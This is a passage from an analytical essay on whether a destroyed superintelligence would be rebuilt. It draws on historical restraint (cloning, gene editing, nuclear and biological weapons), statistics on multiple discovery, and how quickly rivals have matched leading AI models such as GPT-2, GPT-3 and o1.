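Matthijs Maas, who studies AI governance, lists many more cases in Verfassungsblog's *Paths Untaken* (2022). English investors neglected mechanised sawmills for centuries because they wrongly believed Parliament had outlawed them. The US, Britain and the Soviet Union gave up on "death dust", a radiological weapon. Maas thinks people underestimate how common restraint is, because histories barely mention abandoned plans and people later assume the technology would never have worked.

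Some of these cases are more relevant to rebuilding than others. Penicillin and the sawmills were delayed because people overlooked an opportunity or misunderstood the law, and nobody would overlook superintelligence after somebody had built it. The useful cases are those where people knew roughly what they could make and held back. In a later essay, *No True Scotland*, Maas warns against dismissing awkward examples just because they come from distant societies, since a theory that excludes every counterexample can't be tested. The warning is fair, but an example is still stronger evidence if the people in it faced pressures like those on AI developers.

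### Whether belief in a race helps to cause it

Fisher and Severini (2025) conclude in *Making AI Inevitable* that if human-level AI does become inevitable, it will be in large part because enough powerful competitors believe it is. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) similarly says that one assumption behind the case for racing is that another country is already racing or soon will be.

Grace's simple games show how this could work. Two players each decide whether to build. A player who builds loses 1 unit, and a player who builds alone also takes 10 units from the other. But Grace assumes that if anyone builds, there is a 50% chance of a disaster in which both players lose 10 units and nobody takes anything. If your rival builds, you lose 6 units on average by building and 10 by holding back. If your rival holds back, you lose 1 unit on average by building and nothing by holding back. Each player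 therefore does best by copying the other, as in the trust dilemma that *The Manhattan Trap* describes.

The same payoffs give a rule for other levels of danger. If p is the chance of disaster and q is the chance that the rival builds, building is the better choice when

q > (20p − 9) / 10p.

| Chance of disaster if anyone builds | When building is the better choice |
|---|---|
| 40% | Always |
| 50% | If the rival is more than 20% likely to build |
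| 60% | If the rival is more than 50% likely to build |
| 70% | If the rival is more than 71% likely to build |
| 80% | If the rival is more than 88% likely to build |
| 90% or more | Never |

A player who expects an 80% chance of disaster should normally hold back, but should build if certain that the rival will. If both players are certain of this, both build, and each sees the other's decision as proof that they were right. The payoffs are invented, but they illustrate how belief in inevitability can cause a race among people who think the danger is considerable but not overwhelming. This belief makes no difference to those who think the danger is small, because they would build anyway.

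O'Sullivan, in *The Politics Of Superintelligence* (2025), describes other ways the belief could fulfil itself. Investors fund companies because they think human-level AI is near, researchers move to the work that gets funded, and governments delay regulation to avoid handicapping their own companies. Other approaches to AI then lack money and staff, which makes the prediction look correct. O'Sullivan also objects, separately from this argument, that researchers have been promising human-level AI "in a couple of decades" since the mid-20th century. That record is a good reason to distrust predicted dates, but it is weak evidence about 2026, when AI systems were already doing much of the work of building their successors.

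There is some evidence that politicians have absorbed the idea that AI can't be stopped. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026) examines US Senate hearings on AI from 2023 and 2024. A vice president of the chip company Nvidia testified that "the AI genie is already out of the bottle", and Senator Cory Booker used the same metaphor. Senator Richard Blumenthal, who chaired the subcommittee, said that some experts wanted a pause but that he didn't think it would happen, and he compared the situation to a gold rush. According to the study, industry witnesses called AI unstoppable while also warning that heavy regulation could stall it. These claims are compatible if the witnesses meant that regulation would only move the work abroad, but then they needed to show that the work would move.

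The hearings show that the belief is common in Washington, but not that it changed any decision, since Blumenthal may have been right about the votes. A company that earns money from each stronger model also has a reason to build the next one even if it thinks nobody else would.

### Cloned and edited babies

In February 1997 Scottish researchers announced that they had cloned a sheep, Dolly, from an adult's cell. They had needed 277 attempts to produce one lamb. A few doctors said they would clone people, and some infertile couples and bereaved parents wanted them to. In December 2002 Clonaid, a company linked to a religious movement that believes aliens created life on Earth, announced the birth of a cloned girl but never provided evidence.

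Nobody has credibly shown a cloned baby in almost 30 years, though the science has moved closer to making one possible. Researchers in Oregon obtained stem cells from cloned human embryos in 2013, and a Chinese team announced two cloned monkeys in 2018. The monkeys were the only surviving young from 79 embryos implanted in 21 females, so cloning a person would still have been very dangerous for mother and child. That danger held people back, as did national bans, the likely end of any doctor's career and a lack of customers. The United Nations adopted only a non-binding declaration against human cloning. Grace writes that many countries have barely pursued human cloning and genetic manipulation, without any explicit agreement, even though both might have made those countries more competitive.

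Heritable genome editing means changing the DNA of an embryo so that the child can pass the change on. It became much easier after 2012 with CRISPR, a cheap tool for cutting DNA at a chosen place. In November 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos his team had edited to try to disable a gene that HIV uses to enter cells. A third edited child was born later. Several American scientists had known something about the plan, but none made it public.

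The aftermath is the closest parallel in this history to the thought experiment. A small team had done something new with equipment that many laboratories own, and the world knew that it worked. In December 2019 a court in Shenzhen sentenced He Jiankui to three years in prison, and China later made implanting an edited human embryo a crime. A Russian biologist, Denis Rebrikov, said in 2019 that he wanted to edit embryos too, but he did not announce a birth. By late 2025, seven years after the twins were born, nobody had publicly confirmed another edited baby.

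So a first success does not always lead quickly to a second, even if the method is cheap. However, restraint had already failed once, because the authorities acted only after the twins were born. The harm from that gene-editing breach fell on three children, but a single breach that produced a superintelligence its makers couldn't control might be disastrous.

The restraint is also weakening. In 2025 several American start-ups said they were working towards editing embryos to prevent disease, and one of them, Preventive, raised about $30 million. The same year, three scientific and industry bodies for gene and cell therapy called for a ten-year moratorium. Until now, demand has been low partly because most parents who carry a genetic disease can have doctors test their embryos and implant a healthy one.

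### The spread of nuclear weapons

Nuclear weapons are a harder test of this view, because many governments badly wanted them. In March 1963, when four countries had them, President John F. Kennedy said he feared there might be 10 nuclear powers by 1970 and 15 or 20 by 1975.

| Year | Kennedy's fear | Countries with nuclear weapons |
|---|---|---|
| 1963 | | 4 |
| 1970 | 10 | 6, counting Israel, which has never confirmed having them |
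| 1975 | 15 or 20 | 7, counting India, which had tested one device |
| 2026 | | 9 |

*World nuclear forces* (Kristensen and Korda, 2026) lists nine nuclear-armed states: the US, Russia, Britain, France, China, India, Pakistan, North Korea and Israel. According to Verfassungsblog, states have undertaken or considered some 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programmes and abandoned most of them. South Africa built six bombs and dismantled them around 1990.

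Kennedy had added "unless we are successful", so the low count does not mean that he was wrong. Governments negotiated the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, and the US promised to defend many allies and pressed South Korea and Taiwan to end their programmes. Bomb-grade uranium and plutonium were also expensive and difficult to make. Some countries would probably have stopped anyway because of the cost or public opposition, so it is hard to say how much of the difference is due to policy.

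This is good evidence against the claim that everyone who can build a powerful weapon will do so, but much weaker support for the hope that nobody would rebuild a superintelligence. In the 63 years after Kennedy spoke, six more countries built nuclear weapons: China, Israel, India, South Africa, Pakistan and North Korea. That is about 0.095 a year. If second superintelligences arrived at the same rate, the average wait would be about ten and a half years. For a 90% chance of 30 years without one, the rate would have to be about 27 times lower.

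North Korea is a particularly discouraging case, because it tested a bomb in 2006 despite being poor and isolated. No other country has acquired nuclear weapons since, but restraint is under strain. Kristensen and Korda estimate that military stockpiles grew by roughly 130 warheads in 2025. Tytti Erasto of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute told the German broadcaster DW that Finland and Sweden had changed their nuclear policies drastically since Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022 and they joined NATO. Those changes still fall far short of building a bomb.

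### Mirror bacteria

Many of the molecules of life are left- or right-handed, like gloves. Proteins are built from left-handed parts and DNA from right-handed ones. A mirror bacterium would have all of this reversed. Immune systems recognise germs partly by the shape of their molecules, so they might fail to detect it, and the viruses that normally kill bacteria probably couldn't infect it. It might spread through people, animals and plants with little to stop it.

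Nobody can make a mirror bacterium yet. Some synthetic biologists wanted to try, partly out of curiosity about how life works and partly because mirror molecules, which the body breaks down slowly, could make long-lasting drugs. In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in the journal *Science* that mirror bacteria could cause unprecedented harm. They thought making one would take at least another decade, and asked researchers not to try, and funders not to pay for it, unless new evidence showed it would be safe. One of the scientists, Kate Adamala, had stopped her own work towards a mirror cell.

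Scientists met in Paris and Manchester in 2025 to discuss where the limits should be. They broadly supported not making a mirror-image bacterium, but found it harder to agree about earlier steps, such as making a mirror-image ribosome, the machine cells use to make proteins. A mirror ribosome would be useful for producing drugs but also remove one of the main obstacles to making a mirror cell.

Nobody can make a mirror bacterium yet, so two years of restraint is weak evidence that the restraint will last. It shows that researchers are sometimes willing to give up their own projects before a disaster and without waiting for a law. But these researchers had unusually strong incentives to stop, because a mirror bacterium would threaten whoever made it. That puts it in the bottom row of Grace's game, where building never benefits the builder. AI developers disagree about which row they are in.

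### The Soviet biological weapons programme

The Biological Weapons Convention, which countries began signing in 1972, bans the development, production and stockpiling of biological weapons. The US had ended its offensive programme in 1969. The Soviet Union signed and then secretly expanded its programme. From the early 1970s, much of the work went on inside Biopreparat, an organisation that pretended to do civilian research on vaccines and other medicines. At its height the programme employed tens of thousands of people, who worked on weapons using anthrax, plague and smallpox.

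In April 1979 anthrax escaped from a military site in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The Soviet government blamed contaminated meat. American officials suspected the truth but couldn't prove it, and the Biological Weapons Convention, which the Soviet Union had signed in 1972, gave nobody the right to inspect. Western governments learned how large the Soviet biological weapons programme was only when one of its senior scientists, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected to Britain in 1989. President Boris Yeltsin admitted to the programme in 1992.

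This failure is especially discouraging for anyone who hopes to restrain AI. The Soviet Union, one of the two most powerful countries in the world, broke a ban it had helped to write, on a very large scale, and got away with it for most of that time. It also kept the secret among far more people than a leading AI company employs. Ken Alibek, a deputy head of Biopreparat who moved to the US in 1992, recalled that he and his colleagues had believed the Americans were secretly doing the same. He changed his mind only after visiting the former American sites in 1991. That belief had helped to keep the Soviet program going for years after the American one had ended.

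The case also weakens Maas's point that people underestimate restraint because abandoned projects leave few traces, since successful secret projects leave few traces too. Without a few defectors and an accident, the Soviet Union might still appear on lists of countries that gave up biological weapons.

### How AI compares

| | Profit | Military value | Visibility of the work | Scarce equipment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
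| Human cloning | Small | Almost none | Low | None |
| Heritable editing | Small so far | Very little | Low before a birth | None |
| Nuclear weapons | Little | Very high | Fairly high | Bomb-grade uranium or plutonium |
| Mirror bacteria | Small | Doubtful, since they could kill the user's own people | Low | Few laboratories have the skills |
| Soviet biological weapons | None | High, in the view of Soviet planners | Very low | None; ordinary fermenters would do |
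| Advanced AI | Enormous | Very high | High for large training runs, low for research | Very large numbers of advanced chips |

Restraint lasted longest where the technology offered little profit or military advantage, even though the work was easy to hide. The Soviet programme seemed militarily useful and was also easy to hide, and restraint failed completely. Nuclear weapons had great military value too, but they needed scarce materials and large plants, and restraint partly succeeded. AI is most like nuclear weapons in this respect, but it also makes money, which makes restraint harder. Five technologies are too few to prove a rule, especially since they differ in many other ways.

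Maas acknowledges that countries have found it easier to give up technologies that took many uncertain steps to build and earned nothing along the way, that belonged to a single institution, or that the public disliked. AI has these features only weakly or not at all.

Defenders of the rebuilding argument go further and say that people have only ever given up technologies they didn't need. Mechanize, a company that wants to automate the whole economy, makes this case in a post quoted at length in Drago's *Technocalvinism* (2025). It argues that countries can restrict nuclear power because coal and gas do much the same job, but that many countries built nuclear weapons, which have no substitute, despite international efforts to stop them. Mechanize concludes that people may be able to delay or regulate a technology with overwhelming advantages, but not to forgo it.

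Drago replies that this can't be tested, because whenever people have given up a technology, Mechanize can say its advantages weren't decisive. That is partly fair, but Mechanize does name a test case in advance, nuclear weapons, and the result is mixed. Most countries that considered building them went without, often because the United States had promised to defend them. A country that could rely on an ally's AI might likewise feel less need to build its own, but that wouldn't restrain the ally.

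Substitutes for superintelligence can also improve. Drago's example is renewable energy, which couldn't compete with fossil fuels until governments had subsidised it for years. Drago hopes that investment could do the same for AI that assists workers instead of replacing them. In *What if we just…didn’t build AGI?*, natezsharpe would move money from frontier AI into "tool AI" and defensive systems. If narrower systems could cure diseases and write software well enough, fewer people would want a superintelligence for those purposes. Such systems would not satisfy a government that wanted a superintelligence in order to dominate its rivals.

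Mechanize also underrates the last column of the table. Anyone with a good biology laboratory could attempt what He Jiankui did, and the Soviet Union could hide its weapons plants among vaccine factories. But TSMC, in Taiwan, makes most of the chips for leading AI models, using lithography machines bought from a single Dutch company, ASML. The data centres are huge and use so much electricity that governments can hardly miss them. So although AI could bring a great deal of money and power, restricting it is more practical than restricting biological weapons was, if governments want to do it.

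This advantage is limited. Few people have a peaceful use for bomb-grade uranium, while companies buy millions of AI chips for ordinary business. The advantage will also shrink as training methods improve.

Coordination also doesn't have to stay as poor as it is now. In *Jan Kulveit's Shortform*, Kulveit objects that Mechanize ignores the possibility of humanity becoming better at acting deliberately. The Non-Proliferation Treaty is an example of such an improvement, since it came five years after Kennedy's forecast.

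"Someone will build it again" can mean that it will happen soon, that it will happen whatever anyone does, or that it will happen eventually. Decades of restraint with another technology are enough to refute the first two as general rules. Human cloning did not come soon after Dolly the sheep, and laws, treaties and professional disapproval changed what people did. But decades of restraint can't refute "eventually". If the chance of someone cloning a person were 2.3% a year, there would be an even chance of seeing no cloned baby for 30 years, but a 90% chance of one within a century. Supporters of a worldwide barrier don't need restraint to last forever, but they do need it to last long enough for the safety research.

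## How often and how soon discoveries and weapons were repeated

Where nobody has held back, a second inventor has often followed soon after the first. Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for a telephone on the same day in 1876. Charles Darwin and Alfred Russel Wallace both arrived at natural selection after reading the same book by Thomas Malthus. Sociologists call a discovery that two or more people make independently a "multiple discovery", or "multiple". Multiples are the main historical evidence for premise 2 of the rebuilding argument, that other people have the ingredients too.

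### Counting multiple discoveries

*Are Inventions Inevitable?* (Ogburn and Thomas, 1922) lists 148 inventions and discoveries that several people made at about the same time. According to *Convergence* (Kelly, 2010), the two Columbia University sociologists found these cases by searching scientists' biographies, letters and notebooks from 1420 to 1901. They concluded that an invention is inevitable once its preconditions are in place. For example, at least six men claimed to have independently thought of running a railway on electricity, which seemed an obvious step for anyone who knew about railways and electric motors.

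In 1961 the sociologist Robert Merton reported on more than 260 multiples, which are discoveries made independently by more than one person. He pointed out that scholars had repeatedly rediscovered the idea of multiple discovery itself. He went further than Ogburn and Thomas by hypothesizing "that all scientific discoveries are in principle multiples", in a passage quoted in *Classics in Historiography of Science*. On this view, discoveries that only one person made need a special explanation. Often the explanation is that other people gave up when they heard the news. Kelly quotes the mathematician Jacques Hadamard, who described dropping a set of questions after seeing that several others had begun to work on them.

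The number of multiples depends heavily on what counts as the same discovery. Kelly cites a history that lists 23 inventors of incandescent bulbs before Thomas Edison, but many of those bulbs were impractical. In *How Common Is Multiple Invention?*, Potter (2025) took about 190 major inventions from 1800 to 1970 and looked for other people who had described a workable version, made a serious attempt, or succeeded or nearly succeeded. He found at least one of these for 105 inventions (55%), and several successes or near-successes for 72 (38%). His approach is more systematic than the older lists because he chose the inventions before checking whether they were multiples, though some classifications were still judgement calls.

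The patent scholar Mark Lemley goes further in *The Myth of the Sole Inventor*, claiming that almost all significant new technologies were invented by two or more independent teams at nearly the same time. Potter's count suggests that "almost all" is too strong, even for inventions important enough to have well-documented histories.

Potter also tries to leave out people who copied, such as Thomas Hancock, who apparently developed his process for vulcanising rubber after examining a sample of Charles Goodyear's. Excluding them is sensible in a study of independent invention, but the rebuilding argument doesn't need independence, because someone could rebuild a superintelligence from stolen notes. So these counts leave out many of the people who would matter to that argument.

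### Do multiples show that discoveries are inevitable?

The historian Derek de Solla Price compared discovery to picking apples in *Little Science, Big Science* (1963). Suppose that 1,000 people in blindfolds each reach for one of 1,000 apples at random. Some apples get several hands and some get none. If the average number of hands per apple is μ, the chance that exactly k people reach for a particular apple is approximately

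e^(−μ) μ^k / k!

This is the Poisson distribution, which describes how often rare, independent events coincide. With μ = 1, it predicts that nobody reaches for 37% of the apples, exactly one person reaches for another 37%, and two or more people reach for the remaining 26%. Of the apples that anybody reaches for, about 42% have more than one person reaching for them.

| Number of discoverers | Expected among 1,000 possible discoveries (μ = 1) | Merton's cases |
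|---|---|---|
| 0 | 368 | Unknown |
| 1 | 368 | Not counted |
| 2 | 184 | 179 |
| 3 | 61 | 51 |
| 4 | 15 | 17 |
| 5 | 3 | 6 |
| 6 | 0.5 | 8 |

The match is fairly good, so chance could produce about as many multiples as Merton found while leaving more than a third of the possible discoveries unmade in the period. A long list of multiples therefore doesn't show that every discovery was bound to happen.

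The share of possible discoveries that nobody makes depends on the mean, μ, which one can estimate from the multiples alone. In a Poisson distribution, the ratio of triple to double discoveries is μ/3, so Merton's figures give μ = 3 × 51/179, or 0.85. Comparing quadruple with triple discoveries gives 1.33. The psychologist Dean Simonton, who tested Price's idea on several lists, got about 0.8 from his own large collection, while Ogburn and Thomas's list gives somewhat more than 1. Potter's study allows a separate check because it includes inventions with a single inventor. If 38% of the inventions made were multiples, μ is about 0.9. A mean of 1 is therefore a reasonable round figure. With μ = 0.8, 45% of possible discoveries would go unmade, and 35% of those made would be multiples.

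The 37% in the top row of the table is an extrapolation from the other rows, because historians can't list inventions that nobody made. They also rarely know how many people tried and failed. Merton (1963) acknowledges this problem in *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science*. He says that discoveries are inevitable only under certain "still poorly identified" conditions, and that reducing the number of people working on a problem could make its solution far from inevitable, at least for a time. But in one way the data understate how repeatable discoveries are, because people like Hadamard, who stop when someone else gets ahead, don't appear as second discoverers.

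The table also has 14 discoveries with five or six discoverers, while the model predicts about four. A likely reason is that more people work on the important discoveries. If a discovery attracts enough effort for three successes on average, there is only a 5% chance that nobody makes it, and if anybody does, there is an 84% chance that someone else does too. Superintelligence is a very important discovery, so the average for all inventions probably understates the chance of a second builder.

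### How long the wait might be

Clancy's *How common is independent discovery?* covers ordinary research as well as famous inventions. Several studies suggest that different scientists make about 2–3% of discoveries simultaneously. In structural biology, where researchers deposit their results in a shared database before publication, the figure is 2.9%. Disputes over who invented something first affected only about 0.02% of US patents.

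Clancy uses these figures to estimate the chance that a discovery would go unmade if the original discoverer gave up. If someone else has a 2–3% chance of making it each year, there is a 54–67% chance that nobody will have made it after 20 years. Raising the annual chance to 10% cuts this to 12%. The 10% is only an illustration, but important problems attract more people. The most popular group of proteins in the database had almost 50 times as many submissions as the typical group. Clancy concludes that history's main ideas have a lot of redundancy but its details have little, and that discoveries are most fragile when their importance is clear only afterwards.

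Mathematics during the Cold War supports the claim about fragility. Soviet and American mathematicians worked partly in isolation from each other, and each side found results that the other lacked. The Harvard mathematician Persi Diaconis had been stuck on one problem for 20 years and had asked everyone in America who might know the answer before a Soviet colleague was able to help.

Henry Cavendish's work on electricity is close to a test of what happens when a first discovery is lost, because most of it remained unpublished until 1879, long after his death. In the early 1770s he measured how the force between electric charges falls with distance. Charles-Augustin de Coulomb published the same law in 1785, about 12 years later. By 1781 Cavendish had also found the relationship between voltage and current, which Georg Ohm published in 1827, 46 years later. As Merton emphasises, both discoveries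 were repeated, but the second took decades. Far fewer people were doing physics then, so a similar wait today would probably be shorter.

Some statistics make second inventors look faster than they are. Kelly cites a study of patent disputes in which both sides could show a working model within six months of each other in 45% of cases, and within a year in 70%. But such disputes arise only when inventors file at about the same time, so the sample leaves out inventions that nobody repeated for decades.

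Kelly also reports Simonton's finding that the gap between the first and last discovery in a multiple has shrunk over the centuries. Part of the shrinkage could come from how people compile the lists. If a list ends in 1901, a discovery first made in 1600 can have a gap of 300 years, but one first made in 1890 can have a gap of at most 11. Faster communication also prevents late rediscoveries, because people hear about the first discovery. Potter found little change in the frequency of multiple invention between 1800 and 1970.

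### The first five atomic powers

Theoretical knowledge of nuclear chain reactions spread quickly, but building bombs took much longer. During the Second World War, six teams in France, Germany, the Soviet Union and the United States independently worked out a formula for these reactions. Kelly, drawing on the physicist and historian Spencer Weart, reports that four of the teams treated it only as theory. Two used it in experiments, and only one of those went on to build a bomb.

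*Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb* (Ord, 2022) compares the national programmes as a guide to later technologies, including AI. The table gives the dates of the first tests and the approximate time from each government's full commitment to its first success.

| Country | First test | Years after the US | Full commitment | Years from commitment to test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 16 July 1945 | | 1942 | 3 |
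| Soviet Union | 29 August 1949 | 4.1 | August 1945 | 4 |
| Britain | 3 October 1952 | 7.2 | January 1947 | 6 |
| France | 13 February 1960 | 14.6 | Late 1954 | 5 |
| China | 16 October 1964 | 19.3 | January 1955 | 10 |

Much of the delay for the later countries came before they had fully committed to a bomb. France tested its bomb more than 14 years after the United States, but about five years after it began in earnest. The third column is therefore a poor measure of how long a determined second builder needs. The last column is better, though commitment dates are approximate and each country had done some research before committing.

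The four-year Soviet gap would also have been longer if the Soviet Union had started from nothing. It had an official nuclear programme in 1939, cut it back after the German invasion of 1941, and restarted it on a small scale in 1943. It also had spies in the British and American projects. Klaus Fuchs, a German physicist who worked on the bomb in Britain and then at Los Alamos, passed on very detailed documents. One Soviet estimate put the total at 10,000 typewritten pages. Historians often estimate that espionage saved one to two years, which would put a Soviet test without spies in 1950 or 1951.

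Ord thinks that key ideas leaked to the Soviets between about two months and two years after each breakthrough, despite wartime secrecy. If AI companies leaked as quickly, the leaders in Alexander's Plan C would have almost no lead left for safety work. But Ord acknowledges that Soviet spying may have succeeded for unusual reasons, including how many Western scientists and students sympathised with communism.

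Soviet scientists also learned from the secrecy itself. In 1940 they inferred that the Americans were working on a bomb because the names of prominent physicists had stopped appearing in journals.

Germany's failure to build an atomic bomb shows that talent, a motive and an early start may not be enough. German chemists discovered fission in December 1938, and the army had a secret project by the following spring, well before the American effort became serious. But in 1942 German officials decided that a bomb was unlikely to be ready in time to affect the war, and kept the project small. By the end of the war, the project still had not achieved a self-sustaining chain reaction. Allied sabotage and bombing had slowed the work, and the Nazis had driven many leading physicists out of the country.

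The main difference was probably the scale of the effort. At its peak, the American project employed about one in every thousand people in the country. The United States itself wasted most of three years on a badly run, underfunded committee, then spent more than a hundred times as much in the next three. If the German government had been sure a bomb was achievable, it might have spent more, though it would have struggled to match American industry during a war.

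### Knowing that it works

Ord calls the feasibility of atomic weapons one of the most important secrets of the war. Before 1945 nobody knew whether a bomb would take years or decades, or how much it would cost, so a government could spend a huge amount of money and get nothing if it stopped too soon.

Suppose a project costs 10 units and a success is worth 30. A government that thinks the project has a 25% chance of working expects to get back 7.5 units, so it doesn't start. Then another country succeeds. If the first government now thinks its own chance is 80%, it expects to get back 24 units, and the project looks well worth starting, even though the government has learned nothing about how to do the work.

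Knowing that something is possible also helps researchers, because when an approach fails they can look for the mistake instead of wondering whether the whole idea is hopeless. In August 1945 the British were holding ten German scientists at Farm Hall, a country house in England, and secretly recording their conversations. When the scientists heard that an atomic bomb had been dropped on Hiroshima, Werner Heisenberg at first refused to believe it. About a week later he gave the others a broadly correct lecture on how the bomb must have worked. News reports had given them some clues, but most of what he needed was physics he already knew.

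The Soviet government greatly expanded its nuclear weapons programme straight after Hiroshima. The bombing proved that an atomic bomb would work, but it also showed that a rival had this terrifying weapon and was willing to use it. Destroying a superintelligence would leave only the proof that one could be built, so other governments might hurry less than Stalin did, unless they expected the original builder to try again.

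They would also need to hear about it. If a lone researcher built a superintelligence and erased it without telling anyone, the case would be more like Cavendish's.

### The Nth Country Experiment

In the 1960s Lawrence Livermore Laboratory, one of the two main American centres for designing nuclear weapons, ran the Nth Country Experiment to test how far a small group could get in designing a bomb with public knowledge. The "Nth" country was the unknown next one to get the bomb. The National Security Archive (2025), a research institute in Washington, has published the declassified records, from which the US government removed almost everything about the design.

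The experiment began in the spring of 1964 with two physicists who had recently finished their doctorates, David Dobson and David Pipkorn. Robert Selden joined in March 1965, and Pipkorn left in 1966. Their task was to produce a credible design for a weapon that would give a small country significant influence abroad. They could use only unclassified sources, though the laboratory let them run calculations on its computers.

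The organisers worried that the three might pick up hints from the experts around them. To prevent this, they kept the three apart from the rest of the laboratory and made them communicate with the supervising committee in writing, so that nobody could give anything away with a facial expression.

The laboratory had expected the experiment to take a year. Dobson and Selden finished their report in December 1966, and the experiment ended with a hypothetical test in April 1967, three years after it began. The physicists had worked part-time, and the total recorded effort was three person-years.

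Nobody built the device. Experienced weapons scientists judged the design on paper instead. After Dobson and Selden's last briefing at the laboratory, James Frank, a veteran designer who had overseen the work, told them that the device would have produced an explosion of the same order of magnitude as the one at Hiroshima. The experts presumably knew what a working design looked like, but their opinion is weaker evidence than a test.

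The physicists thought they had two advantages over the wartime scientists at Los Alamos. They knew a bomb was possible, and they could read 20 years of research published since 1942. Their work is good evidence that a second group can repeat the intellectual part of a large project with far fewer people. It does not show how much each advantage helped, because there was no comparison group that lacked one of them.

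It also doesn't show that anyone could do it. When asked whether any three physicists would have succeeded, Frank suggested not, since the laboratory had chosen people from the top quarter of American physics PhDs.

The experiment produced only a design on paper and left out the most expensive part of a real programme, obtaining the nuclear material. The final report estimated that a country would need about $60 million for the plants and $10 million a year to run them, with several hundred staff. The physicists didn't have to raise that money, hide the buildings or train the workers. They also didn't have to make and assemble the parts, which takes practical skills that are hard to learn from documents.

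Someone with a complete recipe for a superintelligence might similarly lack the chips to train it. But the comparison no longer holds once a trained model exists, because its weights, unlike a bomb, are easy to copy.

### What made second builders faster or slower

| First and second success | Gap | Were others already working on it? | Did they know it was possible? | Did it need scarce materials or large plants? |
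|---|---|---|---|---|
| Telephone: Bell and Gray | Same day | Yes | No | No |
| Transistor: Bell Labs and a Westinghouse laboratory in Paris | Months | Yes | No | No |
| Hydrogen bomb: United States and Soviet Union | 1 to 3 years, depending on which Soviet test counts | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Atomic bomb: United States and Soviet Union | 4 years | Yes | Yes, from 1945 | Yes |
| Law of electric force: Cavendish and Coulomb | About 12 years | Few | No | No |
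| Law of electric current: Cavendish and Ohm | 46 years | Few | No | No |

These famous cases aren't a random sample, but they suggest that the gap depends most on how many people are already working on the problem. Bell and Gray didn't need proof that a telephone was possible, because both were already close to building one. Proof matters more when a project is so expensive that people hesitate to start it.

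A shortage of uranium after the war delayed the Soviet atomic bomb, even though the government knew a bomb could be built and had spies and enormous resources. The uranium it seized in Germany brought its first reactor into operation about a year sooner. After testing an atomic bomb, the Soviet Union followed the Americans to a hydrogen bomb much more quickly, partly because it already had the plants and the people.

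Superintelligence resembles the telephone in that several well-funded companies are already trying to build it, which suggests a short gap before a second one is built. But like the bomb, it requires large amounts of scarce equipment, which could make the gap longer for anyone who doesn't have that equipment yet. Companies that already have it are in a similar position to the Soviet Union in 1949, because they have done most of the expensive preparation.

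It is harder to estimate how soon someone would repeat the work of the lone researcher in the thought experiment. If one person could build a superintelligence before any of the large companies, the method must need little equipment, so many people could repeat it. But it might also depend on an idea that thousands of experts had missed. Lemley notes that inventions that really have only one inventor often result from an accident or an error in an experiment. If the researcher had found the method that way, told nobody and then lost everything, it might be a long time before someone else found it. If the researcher had taken the next obvious step a few weeks before everyone else, the wait could be as short as it was for the telephone.

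## How quickly rivals have matched leading AI systems

A developer can match a rival's AI by building an equivalent independently, by copying it (for example, through distillation or the rival's published methods), or by stealing its weights. Only independent development fully tests the rebuilding argument, because it shows that a second group could have succeeded even if the first had never existed. Copying and theft still matter to a government that wants to know how long it has before others catch up.

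A rival can match a system almost instantly by stealing it. In February 2023 Meta began giving researchers the weights of its LLaMA models on request. About a week later somebody posted a link on the forum 4chan that let anyone download them.

### From GPT-2 to DeepSeek-R1

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that could write passable news stories. It published a paper on the method but withheld the largest version for fear that people would use it to produce disinformation. In August, six months later, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, two recent master's graduates of Brown University, released their own version of the same size, which they had trained with about $50,000 of cloud computing. The public could download it 11 weeks before OpenAI released the original. Gokaslan and Cohen had modest means, but OpenAI had already published most of what they needed to know.

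GPT-3, which OpenAI described in May 2020, was over a hundred times larger than GPT-2 and took longer to match in public. Ben Cottier studied the models that followed it in *Understanding the Diffusion of Large Language Models* (2022). Most of their developers built variations on GPT-3 instead of copying it, and Cottier concluded that access to compute was the main obstacle for others. Meta's OPT-175B, a deliberate replication, came out 23 months after the GPT-3 paper. DeepMind had trained a stronger model, Gopher, by December 2020, seven months after the paper, but did not announce it for another year. Anyone relying on public announcements in 2021 would therefore have greatly overestimated OpenAI's lead over DeepMind.

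Open-weight models took about as long to catch up with the next generation. According to SemiAnalysis, a chip-industry research firm, none matched GPT-3.5 Turbo, released in March 2023, until July 2024. DeepSeek-V3 then matched GPT-4o within seven months, with almost the same combined score on four benchmarks.

OpenAI's o1 was harder to copy. It was a "reasoning" model, which writes out a long chain of working before it answers, and OpenAI hid the full working from users, partly to keep competitors from using it. OpenAI released a preview on 12 September 2024, and Epoch AI, a research group that measures AI progress, dates the full version to 17 December. The Chinese company DeepSeek released its own reasoning model, R1, on 20 January 2025, four months after the preview and five weeks after the full version. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that R1 rivalled o1 at a thirtieth of the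 cost.

DeepSeek published a detailed account of how it had trained R1, mainly by reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check. OpenAI had disclosed only the broad idea, so DeepSeek must have worked out much of the method itself. But OpenAI soon said it had evidence that DeepSeek had distilled its models, meaning trained on their outputs. DeepSeek later denied doing so deliberately but acknowledged that the web pages it trained on contained many answers written by OpenAI's models. R1 is good evidence that a secret method can be matched within months, but weaker evidence that DeepSeek could have done it without OpenAI.

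| Leading system | Follower | Lag | How much help the follower had |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, February 2019 | Gokaslan and Cohen's copy, August 2019 | 6 months | A published method |
| GPT-3, May 2020 | Gopher, trained by December 2020 | 7 months (18 until the announcement) | A published method, but DeepMind had its own research |
| GPT-3, May 2020 | OPT-175B, May 2022 | 23 months | A published method |
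| GPT-4o, May 2024 | DeepSeek-V3, December 2024 | 7 months | Disputed |
| o1-preview, September 2024 | DeepSeek-R1, January 2025 | 4 months | The broad idea; disputed beyond that |

### How far open-weight models trail in 2026

The lag measured from a single case depends on which two models one compares. Epoch AI tries to avoid this by combining many benchmarks into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), and measuring the lag on every day of a period. For each day, it takes the best open-weight model then available and finds the most recent date on which the best model of any kind was not significantly better. The lag is the time since that date, so it grows daily until somebody releases a stronger open-weight model, and then it drops.

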